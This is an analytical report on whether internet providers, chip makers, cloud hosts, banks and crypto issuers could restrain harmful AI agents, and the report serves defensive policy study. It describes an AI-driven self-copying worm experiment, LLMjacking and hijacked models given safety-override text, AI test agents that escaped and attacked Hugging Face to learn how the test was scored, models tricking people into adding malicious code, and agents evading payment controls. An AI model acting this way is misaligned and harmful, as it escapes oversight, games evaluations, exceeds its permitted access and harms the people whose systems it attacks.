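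Most websites and apps now encrypt traffic between the user's device and the service, so the access provider can't read the page, message or file. The provider can still see the network address at the other end, the time and the amount of data. It can often see the website's name too, because many devices still look up or announce that name without encryption. If the user has a virtual private network (VPN) turned on, which passes all traffic through an intermediary, the provider sees only a connection to the VPN company.

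To the access provider, an agent filling in a form on a bank's website looks much like a person doing the same. Running the model produces no traffic if the weights are on the customer's machine. Crude abuse is easier to recognise, because a machine that suddenly contacts millions of addresses or floods one of them with data produces an unusual traffic pattern even when the data is encrypted. Providers do block or disconnect such machines. An agent that sends a few carefully chosen messages doesn't produce such a pattern.

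The law regulates access providers heavily, but for other purposes. Since 1994, American law has required carriers to build networks that can intercept a customer's communications under a court order. Many countries require an identity document for a mobile connection, and a fixed line has a billing address. Courts in several countries can order providers to block particular sites. These duties help investigators who already have a suspect, an address or a site.

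Other rules discourage providers from judging traffic by its purpose. The EU's Digital Services Act shields a company that only carries data from liability for its content if, among other conditions, the company does not select the recipient. The act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. A 2015 EU regulation requires providers to treat traffic equally, with exceptions for legal orders, security and congestion. In the United States, a federal appeals court struck down the equivalent federal rules in January 2025. Providers there are therefore freer to treat traffic differently, but encryption still limits the information they could use to do so.

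If lawmakers required access providers to determine the purpose of encrypted traffic, the providers would need to read its contents, including everyone's banking, medical and private messages. An operator could still hide a file's contents by encrypting it before sending it, or hide their identity by connecting through a café's Wi-Fi. The access provider is therefore most useful after the harm, when it can match an IP address in a victim's logs to a subscriber, though that subscriber may be the owner of a hijacked computer.

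### Chips and electricity

A local agent still needs a processor and power, and both come from regulated industries. Chips in particular seem to meet the test of having few suppliers, since Nvidia dominates the market for AI processors and one Taiwanese company manufactures most of the advanced ones.

The main legal control on these chips applies to exports. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to send the most powerful AI processors to China. It extended the rules to more chips and countries a year later and has revised them since. The controls can make it harder for a company in a restricted country to assemble the hardware for a trillion-parameter model. They don't require a shop in the United States or France to ask why a customer wants a gaming card, and they don't govern what the customer runs on it.

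The 2023 rules did cover the top consumer gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. Nvidia responded with a slower version for China that stayed below the limit but kept the 24 GB. Memory determines which models fit on a card, so the slower version could run the same models as the original, somewhat more slowly.

A manufacturer also has no routine chance to cut off a graphics card after selling it, whereas a bank can refuse a customer's next payment. Owners can resell their cards without telling anyone. Proposals to build location checks into exported chips would apply only to new chips. The cards already in use become more capable as developers fit more ability into small models, so local agents would keep improving for some time even if all sales stopped.

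An agent needs electricity continuously, but too little to stand out. A graphics card that draws 600 watts uses 14.4 kilowatt-hours in a day, less than half as much as a 1,500-watt heater. The power company measures consumption and can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, but it can't tell whether a card is being used to write fraudulent emails or to run a game. An unattended agent depends more on the bill being paid, because it stops when the household loses power unless it has already copied itself elsewhere.

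## Cyber intrusion and stolen computing power

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system. The intruder may want to steal data, spy on the owner, lock files for ransom or use the machine for other work. Unlike most harms, intrusion requires little more than a computer and an internet connection, which makes it hard to control downstream.

The argument that intrusion largely escapes downstream checks has four premises:

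1. The model can run on hardware that no outside company monitors.
2. The agent can reach its target over an ordinary internet connection.
3. The software for breaking in is free.
4. A successful break-in supplies more machines and credentials.

If the first three are true, an operator can carry out a first break-in without needing anything from a company that could refuse. If the fourth is also true, he can steal what he would otherwise have bought, and each success leaves him less to buy for the next. Identity checks at banks and cloud companies would then do little to keep him out. This argument covers only the break-in, and an intruder who wants to sell data or collect a ransom has further needs.

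### An AI-driven worm in a closed laboratory

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so repairing the flaws they exploited stopped them. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reaches (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). They tested it on an isolated network and withheld the details needed to rebuild it.

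The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025, which they compressed to fit on a single processor with 80 GB of memory but did not retrain. The network had 33 hosts, all virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every host had at least one weakness of a kind common in real companies. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on one machine with no information about the others and ran for 7 days without human help.

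On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The paper reports the 23.1 hosts as 73.8% of the network, but they are 70% of its 33 hosts. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 identified vulnerabilities. The 20.4 copies are 61.8% of the hosts, as the paper states.

Most attempts failed. Over the 15 runs, the worm made 954 attempts, found the right weakness in 785, took control in 346 and copied itself in 306 (32%). When it found the weakness but still failed, the usual cause was faulty attack code. The worm still got through most of the network because its copies kept returning to machines that had resisted earlier attempts. A small model's errors matter much less when nobody notices them and it can retry freely.

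During a run, the worm used no commercial model, rented server, customer account or payment. Guan and colleagues deliberately excluded stolen access to commercial AI services to make this point, and they call AI companies' safeguards "structurally irrelevant" to the worm's spread. The worm needed ordinary software packages, which the laboratory supplied from a local store instead of the internet. Outside the laboratory, anyone can download such packages from public archives without identifying themselves. The worm therefore had outside dependencies, but none gave a company a realistic chance to notice the misuse and refuse service.

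The researchers also supplied the computing power in the main runs, where every copy sent its requests to a shared pool of their processors. Five of the 33 hosts represented machines with a suitable processor, but the worm did not have to install its model on them. The researchers tested that step separately on machines with real processors, and the worm installed the model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm could therefore do each part of the job, but no run showed it running for a week on processors it had taken over itself. The researchers acknowledge that the setup of the main runs may have made the worm appear to spread faster than it otherwise would.

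The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every host was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus or detection software. In a real company, the worm would spend much of its time probing machines it couldn't infect, which staff could notice. The researchers had left out any features for hiding. They estimate that the worm took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly three machines a day. A security team that cleaned machines at that rate, and fixed their weaknesses so that other copies couldn't retake them, might have kept up, but the experiment didn't test this.

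### How far the premises hold

The worm supports the first premise for attacks that exploit known weaknesses. It needed only one processor, though a more expensive one than a gaming card. The strongest open models, such as the one AISI tested, need a small server. An operator can therefore do without an AI company more easily when attacking poorly maintained systems than when attacking a well-defended bank.

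A local model can also exploit flaws that became public after its training. Guan and colleagues included three hosts with such flaws. The worm could consult published descriptions of the flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts on those hosts. How long an old model stays dangerous will depend partly on how quickly organisations repair newly announced flaws.

An intruder needs only an ordinary connection to reach a machine that is exposed to the internet, but many valuable machines sit behind a company's outer defences. The worm in the experiment started on a machine already inside those defences. To get inside, a real intruder needs an exposed system, a stolen password or an employee who can be deceived. Deceiving an employee usually requires an email, call or message, and therefore an account with a company that carries it.

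Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that in AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick real people into adding malicious code to an open-source project. A person can refuse such a request, and the site that hosts the project can close the account behind it, but these obstacles exist on only some routes into a system.

An operator who fears that the police will trace him through his internet provider also wants to route his traffic through another machine, which he can rent or hijack. An operator beyond the reach of the police, or an unattended agent, has less reason to do this.

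The third premise is largely correct. Security professionals publish attack software because they use it to test their own networks, and nobody can withdraw it from criminals without also withdrawing it from the professionals. Guan and colleagues found that their agent did about as well without the standard testing software as with it. Knowledge of undisclosed flaws can be expensive, but most real attacks rely on known flaws and careless configuration.

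The scaffolding is harder to get. In the experiment, it broke the work into stages and gave the small model the information it needed at each one. The researchers argue that the limit on what such an agent can do depends more on this design than on the model's raw ability. A criminal would have to build something similar or find someone who has. But scaffolding is software, so once one person publishes or sells it, others can copy it at almost no cost.

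### Theft as a substitute for purchase

Actual crimes provide plenty of evidence for the fourth premise. The CyberWire describes an attacker, observed by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, who used AI agents to build and launch a campaign that collected thousands of credentials. This took less than six hours, and the agents used compromised cloud infrastructure.

An intruder who steals a credential gets an account whose owner has already passed the identity check and supplied a payment card, so a stricter check at sign-up would not stop the intruder. Monitoring how the account is used can still work, because the cloud company may notice a sudden change from the owner's usual activity.

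Intruders also steal access to AI models, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled that year. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and the largest bills reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026).

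The stolen access has a retail market. One service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. Google's researchers concluded that Jet Night could profit at its prices only by using stolen keys.

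Jet Night's customers already paid less for stolen access than they would have paid for legitimate access. Making it harder to open an account with an AI company would not raise their costs, and it might send Jet Night more customers. But the service was unreliable. It announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. A customer whose agent stops in the middle of a long task may lose more than he saved on the subscription.

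Researchers at the security company Symantec found an agent built to run on hijacked AI models. In the summer of 2026, its operators sent their full instructions to a decoy that the researchers had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was to look for new targets, steal credentials and databases, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The hijacked model would plan and direct this work, while its owner paid to run it. Symantec noted that the operators also gained anonymity and avoided the bans an AI company would impose on their own accounts.

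Because the decoy didn't carry out any of the instructions, Symantec's finding shows what the operators had built and meant to do, but not how well the agent worked or how many victims it had. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were attempts to use stolen keys or to find out what was exposed, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The total is therefore a poor measure of this agent's activity.

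Other researchers have found completed thefts. Microsoft (2026) described intrusions into AI gateways, the programs that connect a company's staff and software to the models it pays for. The attackers took credentials and tried to make money from the computing power. Clark (2026) reported in *LLMjacking evolved* that attackers were using stolen AI computing power to build their own attack agents.

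What the intruder steals determines who can still stop the model:

| What the intruder steals | Whose model does the work | Who can notice | How the use ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key to a commercial AI service | The AI company's | The AI company and the customer who pays | The company refuses the requests or the customer revokes the key |
| Access to a model on the victim's own server | The victim's | The victim | The victim closes the access |
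| A machine with a suitable processor | The intruder's own copy | The victim, and the cloud company if the victim rents the machine | The victim or the cloud company takes the machine back |

An AI company can intervene only when the intruder has stolen a key to its service. The instructions Symantec captured included text meant to override commercial models' safety controls, so the operators evidently expected some hijacked models to refuse.

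### Two cases in which a company could see the agent

The Chinese espionage group that used Claude Code, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, relied on a closed model throughout. Guan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the model carried out 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. All of the model's work passed through accounts that Anthropic could observe. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, closed the accounts and told the organisations affected, then published its report in November. The hacking tools were mostly free, so Anthropic was the main outside supplier that could refuse to serve the group.

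The closure cut the campaign short, but only after the group had broken into a few of its roughly thirty targets. Outsiders also have to take much of the story on trust. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) passed on a request for the technical traces that defenders could use to look for the attack on their own networks.

If the group had run an open model privately, Anthropic would have had no accounts to close and less to learn from. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity in a 2026 Anthropic analysis fitted the catalogue of attack methods that security teams commonly use. But the catalogue had no entries for what set the most dangerous users apart, such as having an agent direct a whole attack. An AI company can see that an agent is directing an attack, but a victim sees only the resulting traffic and may not be able to tell whether a person or a program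 is behind it.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no malicious operator. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills when they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of its system as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

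These agents didn't have to buy or rent anything because OpenAI supplied the models and the computers. They needed only a way out to the internet. OpenAI was the developer, host and operator, so it could see more of the agents' activity than Anthropic could see of GTG-1002's, and it had more power to stop them. But according to its technical report, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which shows that a company with records of misuse still has to check them in time.

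Commentators disagreed over whether the agents had "gone rogue". Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called the incident the clearest warning shot so far, and discussed an article whose headline denied that the models had gone rogue. The answer matters for how developers train and test agents, but it matters less for downstream control, because the agents would have needed the same connection and computers either way.

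### How well the targets are guarded

Even if intruders need little from regulated companies, good defences could still keep most of them out. A 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, was largely about how good those defences are. It began with *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* (Derelict, 2026), which argued that the worm experiment had shown everything an agent needs to spread in the wild. Derelict added that someone could easily give such agents a worse goal than copying themselves, such as attacking hospitals or power companies.

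A commenter on the forum argued that such agents were very unlikely to become an existential threat. The hardware that runs the most advanced models is valuable, so its owners guard it and would switch off and reset a data centre that an agent had openly taken over. An agent that stayed hidden could use only a small part of the hardware. The commenter expected that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power that runs AI models, and that the best models would find and repair weaknesses faster than small, stolen ones could exploit them.

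Several commenters thought this too optimistic about ordinary organisations. One who works in computer security estimated that a moderately skilled attacker could break into at least two out of three companies within a few weeks, after trying to allow for the fact that customers often call only once an attack is under way. The same commenter said hospitals were among the worst defended. Another guessed that a worm using only known attacks would get into about half of American organisations. Neither figure comes from a survey. Derelict also pointed out that defenders have to pay for their computing power, while these agents steal theirs.

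The two sides were partly talking about different machines. A trillion-parameter model needs hardware that somebody probably monitors, but the worm's model needs only one good processor, which could be in a badly run office. The LLMjacking cases also suggest that owners of valuable computing resources are better at ending thefts quickly than at preventing them. Companies lost expensive AI access, sometimes $1 million worth, before they cut the thieves off. This is reassuring about agents that would grow for months on stolen hardware, but much less so about agents that need it only for a short job.

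The prediction that AI will harden targets is similarly incomplete. A strong model can find a weakness and write the repair, but someone at the organisation still has to install it. The security worker said IT departments rarely run even the simple checks that would reveal their most severe problems. Most of the software flaws in the worm experiment were already public, and some were years old. Better models will protect organisations that act on what the models find, so the remaining victims may increasingly be those with the fewest staff.

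Another commenter gave a 20% chance that AI-driven worms would appear in the wild by the end of 2026, and 80% by the end of 2027, but expected them to be more of a nuisance than a catastrophe. The commenter had also objected that the laboratory provided the worm's computing power, which was true of the main runs, but withdrew the objection after Derelict's answer.

How much computing power an intrusion takes will also affect who can attempt one. A commenter cited an estimate that the agents' work in the Hugging Face attack would have cost between $200,000 and $1 million at retail prices. The commenter guessed that purpose-built scaffolding could reduce this to between $1,000 and $10,000, but nobody has tested that guess. At the higher cost, an attacker would need a lot of rented or stolen hardware, which someone might notice, while a few machines might be enough at the lower cost.

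### Where an intruder still meets a company

Hosting providers are the only suppliers that might refuse an intruder before the break-in. Many operations use a server to relay traffic, store stolen data or control hijacked machines. Techzine reports that a large operation to hijack AI services used "bulletproof" hosting, which tolerates abuse, from a provider with thousands of complaints against it. An intruder who finds no such provider can use a hijacked machine instead. Police sometimes seize attackers' servers, but the worm in the experiment had no central server to seize, because its copies could redirect their requests when one machine disappeared.

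The victim's own cloud company can also intervene. It has no reason to doubt the customer's identity, but a spending limit or an alarm for unusual use could stop the theft of computing power within minutes. These measures limit the loss but don't prevent the break-in. They would have greatly reduced the loss for a company that lost nearly $1 million in eight hours, but would do little for one whose database the intruder had already copied.

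Intruders who sell what they steal need a way to reach buyers and take their money. Jet Night had monthly subscribers and a channel on Telegram, a messaging service. Closing such a shop helps future victims, because access to a model is worth stealing only as long as someone uses it. If the shop sells personal data, closing it comes too late for the people whose data was stolen, because the intruder and any earlier buyers still have copies.

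The last step is converting the gains into ordinary money. An operator who mines cryptocurrency on hijacked machines doesn't need a buyer or a payment from the victim, but still needs somewhere to exchange the coins. If an exchange refuses, the refusal comes too late to help the victim, as a blocked ransom payment does, and can only discourage the next attack. This step is absent when a spy wants only information or an unattended worm only copies itself.

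## Money: bank payments, cards and cryptocurrency

Laws against money laundering already require banks to identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicious ones. If agents also have to pay and be paid through banks, a regulator could restrain an agent through its payments even after the developer has lost control of the model. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, made this argument in September 2025 on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog. The Bank doesn't necessarily share his views.

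### Denton's argument

The argument rests on six premises:

1. An agent needs access to money to act at a meaningful scale.
2. Financial activity is quantifiable, so a rule can cap it.
3. It is concentrated in a few institutions, such as large banks, card networks and exchanges.
4. It is detectable, because those institutions can see payments.
5. It is excludable, because they can refuse payments.
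6. Cryptocurrency users still need ordinary money, so they have to pass through on-ramps and off-ramps, the services that convert one into the other.

If all six premises hold, withdrawing financial access would work as a "de facto 'kill switch'". Denton borrows the middle four from the debate over AI chips, where the same properties make computing power easier to regulate. To support the first premise, he lists things an agent could do with money, such as hiring people, buying computing power to copy itself, or advertising to change opinions about AI. In 2023 GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep software out.

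He suggests five possible measures:

- mandatory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the interfaces through which software reaches financial services
- limits on the purpose, number or value of payments from agents' wallets
- a system to flag unusual payments by agents and pass them up for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations

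People's own finances would stay as free as they are now, and governments could relax the measures if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

These measures suit an agent whose owner has declared it. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. A $20 cap on the agent's wallet would have stopped that purchase. But a system with separate rules for people and agents has to detect which of them is paying. If an operator gives an agent his own card, its payments fall under the rules for people, and the caps and emergency powers don't apply.

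### One purchase by card and by stablecoin

Suppose an operator tells an agent to buy a $20 report on a company by card. The operator's bank already knows who he is, because it checked his identity when he opened the account. The agent enters the card details at the seller's checkout, where software that screens out bots may block it. If it gets through, the seller's payment company sends the payment request through the card network to the operator's bank. The bank checks the balance, any spending limit and signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment within seconds. The operator can dispute the charge weeks later.

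British and European rules called strong customer authentication often require banks to verify a payer's identity with two independent elements out of three kinds: something he knows, something he has, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. He must also be aware of the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* raises the question of whether, when an agent pays, the bank is authenticating the customer or the authority he gave the agent. It describes three possible ways to comply. The agent could reuse a credential from an earlier authentication, the customer could authorise the agent once at sign-up, or he could put particular sellers on a trusted list.

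All three depend on a person who authenticated at the start, so they mainly stop an agent that has no human ally, as the messaging company's identity check does. An unattended agent could keep using its former operator's approval until the credential expired or the bank asked for a new one.

Reversing payments mostly protects the buyer. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, American law presumes that a consumer authorised a bank transfer if he gave an agent his credentials, even if the agent then went beyond what he wanted. Credit card rules protect him more, since he can dispute charges for goods that he didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The seller usually bears the loss, and a seller with too many disputes can be dropped by its payment company. This threatens an agent that cheats its customers, but not one that buys supplies for a crime, because both the buyer and the seller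 are content with that sale.

The same purchase could use x402, a payment standard that came out of Coinbase, an American crypto exchange, and the internet company Cloudflare. It proceeds as follows:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the report.
2. The server replies with "Payment Required" (number 402 in the web's list of status codes), the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
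3. The agent signs a payment of $20 in a stablecoin, a crypto token tied to the dollar, and sends its request again.
4. The seller checks the signature and submits the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. It can also have a service called a facilitator do this.
5. The server sends the report.

Cloudflare's *x402* explains that the buyer needs no account or access key. A crypto wallet is essentially a secret key and its matching address, and software can create one without anyone's permission.

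A facilitator can decline payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, as Coinbase's *Facilitator* describes. But the facilitator is optional, so a seller who doesn't want these checks can verify and settle payments itself. Nobody can undo a transfer after it settles, and Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the funds are lost if an agent makes a mistake.

| Who | What they know about the buyer | Can they limit or refuse the payment? | Can they reverse it? |
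|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank (card) | Verified identity | Yes | Yes, through a dispute |
| Card network | The card and its history | Yes | It sets the rules for disputes |
| Seller and its payment company (card) | Details entered at checkout | Yes | They can refund it |
| Exchange that sold the stablecoins | Verified identity, if regulated | Only before the tokens leave | No |
| Facilitator | Wallet address | Yes, if the seller uses one | No |
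| Stablecoin issuer | Usually only the wallet address | It can freeze the address | No, though it may freeze the proceeds |
| Seller (x402) | Wallet address | Yes | It can send the money back |

A card purchase goes through at least two companies that know a customer's name. When payment is in stablecoins, only the exchange knows a customer's name, and an agent that received its tokens from someone else never dealt with an exchange.

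### What the payment protocols prove

Several companies are building systems to make agents' payments more trustworthy. Google's AP2 records what the user authorised in digitally signed statements called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for the goods and another for the payment. A user who is present sees the final basket and signs both. A user who will be absent signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and names the key that the agent will later use to sign the final basket.

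The seller and the company that supplies the payment credential then check that the purchase is within the limits. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must perform these checks, not a language model. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user and each company saw.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, instead limits the credential itself. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how a shopper saves a card in ChatGPT and the seller's payment provider issues a token that works for one purchase. The token has a maximum amount and an expiry date based on what the shopper chose, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. An agent that leaks the token therefore exposes much less than if it had leaked the card number.

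Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay let a seller identify a registered agent, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, which adds that older ways of recognising software, such as by its network address, are easy to fake. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* say that an approved agent signs each request and the seller checks the signature with the agent's public key. The keys belong to a registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The request also shows whether it is for browsing or buying and whether the agent's user already has an account with the seller.

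An x402 payment proves the least because it establishes only that whoever holds the wallet's key agreed to pay a certain amount to a certain address. Owners can list their agents in public registries, but *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, found that most don't and that nobody verifies the claims of those who do.

The other schemes let honest agents through defences that would otherwise treat them as bots, but, as with any agent ID, a malicious operator can operate without them. A registry can confirm that a signature belongs to an approved agent, but not that an unsigned visitor is a person.

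An unregistered agent with an ordinary card therefore meets the same bot detection and fraud checks as any other software, and these are already under pressure. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that malicious transactions by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. Visa has an interest in the figure because it presents its protocol as part of the answer, but the bots clearly didn't need to join an agent scheme to make these transactions.

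In September 2026 Ant International, the payments arm of a Chinese group, began working with Visa and Mastercard on a shared way to recognise trusted agents. Gordon (2026), in *‘Know your agent’*, quotes an executive at a sister company on what a bank needs to ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" The bank can ask these questions only if it knows that it is dealing with an agent.

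### How much agents spend

Anyone can count x402 payments because they appear on public ledgers, but the totals range from a few thousand dollars a month to billions, depending on what the analyst includes. One bridge, a service that moves tokens from one blockchain to another, accounted for 88% of the value in the largest total, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* gives the company's own total, Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* draws on a study with the data firm Artemis, and the investor a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents* gives a monthly estimate.

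| Source | What it counted | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | All payments of x402's technical type on five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion |
| Bitquery | The same, without the bridge | $317 million |
| Hodge | Payments through known facilitators on three blockchains, from May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
| Hodge | The same, without self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million |
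| Coinbase | Payments through its own facilitator on two blockchains | $28 million |
| Visa | Payments from May 2025 to April 2026, without known test and sham trades | $15.0 million |
| a16z crypto | Agents' payments in one month, after filtering | About $1.6 million |

Even the filtered totals include payments by ordinary scripts, which leave the same record on the ledger as payments by agents. Hodge used two tests to try to separate them. The looser test counted any wallet that made small payments of varying size through a facilitator. These wallets accounted for 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or about $1.9 million over sixteen months. The stricter test also required months of activity and either a public registration or payments to more than one seller, which reduced the share to 0.6%, or about $150,000. A simple agent that always buys the same thing at the same price would fail both tests,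 so the true share may be higher.

These figures support Denton's premise that financial activity is quantifiable but weaken the one about detection. Analysts can see the exact amount of every payment and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much of the money is attributable to agents. Bitquery classifies payments mainly by size and destination, and its figures include some odd traffic. One wallet on the Base blockchain made 13.2 million payments of about 0.7 cents each in 52 days, which made up nearly all the visible business of a single seller.

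That wallet also shows why the choice of limit matters. It makes about three payments a second and has spent roughly $92,000 in total. A bank rule that reviewed payments above $100 would never flag it, but a rule that reviewed accounts with more than 1,000 payments a day would flag it within six minutes. Hodge points out that payments like these fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold, so controls built for people fail on both measures. Denton's caps would have to cover the number of payments as well as their size.

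Public ledgers show little about larger purchases. Visa distinguishes tiny payments between programs, which suit stablecoins, from purchases on a person's behalf, such as flights, which suit existing card systems. Card payments leave no public record, so outsiders can't count them as they can count payments on a public ledger.

### Freezing stablecoins, and tokens that nobody can freeze

Denton has good evidence for the premise of concentration. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402 value moved in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Circle controls a list of blocked addresses in the program that keeps track of USDC on a blockchain. An address on the list can't send or receive USDC, even though its owner still holds the key. Tether, whose USDT is the largest stablecoin, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to somebody else, such as a victim of theft.

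These powers can stop a large operation. Garantex, a Russian exchange under American and European sanctions, suspended its services in March 2025 after Tether froze about $28 million there. But an issuer can use these powers only on its own token. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Most of it was ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. Tether froze about $181,000 that had been converted into USDT, or about 0.01% of the theft.

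A freeze also works only if the issuer learns that an address belongs to a harmful agent while the tokens are still there, and an agent can create new addresses for free. An agent that holds $50,000 in USDC for months is exposed to a freeze, but one that holds only a few dollars at a time or keeps its savings in bitcoin has little to lose.

Agents may choose to keep savings in bitcoin and make payments in stablecoins without being told to. Wu describes an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, which gave 36 language models open-ended decisions about money. The models favoured stablecoins in 53% of answers about payments and bitcoin in 79% of answers about long-term savings. Hypothetical choices in a test are weak evidence of what a working agent would do, but they suggest that freezing stablecoins might affect only the money an agent keeps for payments.

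Other parts of the system are also concentrated, but this helps a regulator less. According to Bitquery, twenty wallets submit nine out of ten x402-type payments on Base, and a single wallet funded all twenty. Whoever runs them could refuse many payments, but Bitquery couldn't identify the operator, so a regulator would have nobody to send an order to. Sellers could also switch to another service or submit the payments themselves.

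For tokens without an issuer, Denton relies on the ramps, the services that convert between cryptocurrency and ordinary money. He argues that most important purchases still involve ordinary money, and that exchanges will remain hubs even if the underlying networks are decentralised. Consistent with this, Wu reports that a failure at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 took down Coinbase and several other crypto platforms within minutes. Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running, however, so anyone who already had a wallet could still pay.

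Regulated cryptocurrency exchanges are a better control on people who want to enjoy the money than on software that only needs to keep running, because they can check only those who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. An extortionist who wants a house or a car has to convert his coins, and a regulated exchange will ask who he is. An agent that receives cryptocurrency and spends it on servers doesn't need to convert anything. The server company probably does, because it pays its staff and its electricity bill in dollars. But the exchange then sees an established business with a plausible source of income, and the agent is only one of that business's customers.

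### The case for payments without gatekeepers

Some developers think nobody should have the power to refuse an agent's payments. Spiral, which supports open-source work on bitcoin, worries about people who run open models on their own machines. It believes the large AI companies are negotiating private arrangements with sellers, and that only those companies' agents will be able to buy things as a result. Spiral's *Open-Source AI Needs to Get Serious* warns that this would "box out" independent agents and let a few companies decide what kinds of agent anyone can build.

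Spiral doesn't regard stablecoins as a solution, because one company earns the interest on the reserves and a single key can seize a user's funds. Circle's block list freezes tokens rather than seizing them, though Circle can also change the program's rules. Bitcoin requires no contract with any company. Anyone can create a wallet without the identity checks that keep bots out, and an agent can fund it by charging for its services. Some sellers of domain names, servers, flights and gift cards accept bitcoin.

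a16z crypto makes a more commercial argument, that stablecoins suit a new kind of seller consisting only of a server and a price list, with no website and sometimes no legal entity. A card processor takes on risk for each seller it accepts and struggles to assess one like this, but any developer can accept stablecoins without a processor's approval. The firm also argues that anyone can audit payments on an open ledger, and that programs on a blockchain can restrict what an agent may spend. It discloses that it invests in the crypto industry.

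The complaint about exclusion is fair, because a scheme that admits only approved agents could burden a student more than a fraudster. A student running a legitimate agent locally has no company to register it, while a fraudster with a stolen card may not need a registration. Still, the spending limits that a16z crypto describes bind an agent only if its owner sets them. A malicious operator won't set them, and once an agent is unattended, there is nobody to tighten them.

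Neither group claims that regulators could still cut off a harmful agent if payments were open. They consider that power dangerous in itself or too burdensome for everyone else. Sellers can also block agents at checkout, and Spiral concedes that many who accept bitcoin still use puzzles that keep software out. TFTC, a media company that promotes bitcoin, expects the first prominent case of Circle freezing an agent's account to test whether stablecoin payments are really "permissionless".

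### Who stands behind an agent's bank account

In May 2026 a project called ClawBank announced that its agent, Manfred, had formed its own company. *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, by da Costa, reports that the developer, Justice Conder, said no agent had done so before, to the company's knowledge. A post on Manfred's X account claimed that it had a tax number, a federally insured bank account and a crypto wallet, and added, "I do not need permission to exist." The website Claw Times reported that no human told the agent what to do next at any step.

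These are a company's claims about its own product. Even if accurate, they describe software completing forms, not a bank accepting software as its customer. The American tax authority requires an application for a company's tax number to name a person responsible for the company. A bank opening an account for a new company generally has to identify someone who controls the company. Da Costa's report names neither the bank nor that person. Conder is the obvious candidate, perhaps through Fraction Software, the Ohio firm that Claw Times says he founded, but this is an inference. Deposit insurance protects a depositor's money but doesn't make the depositor independent.

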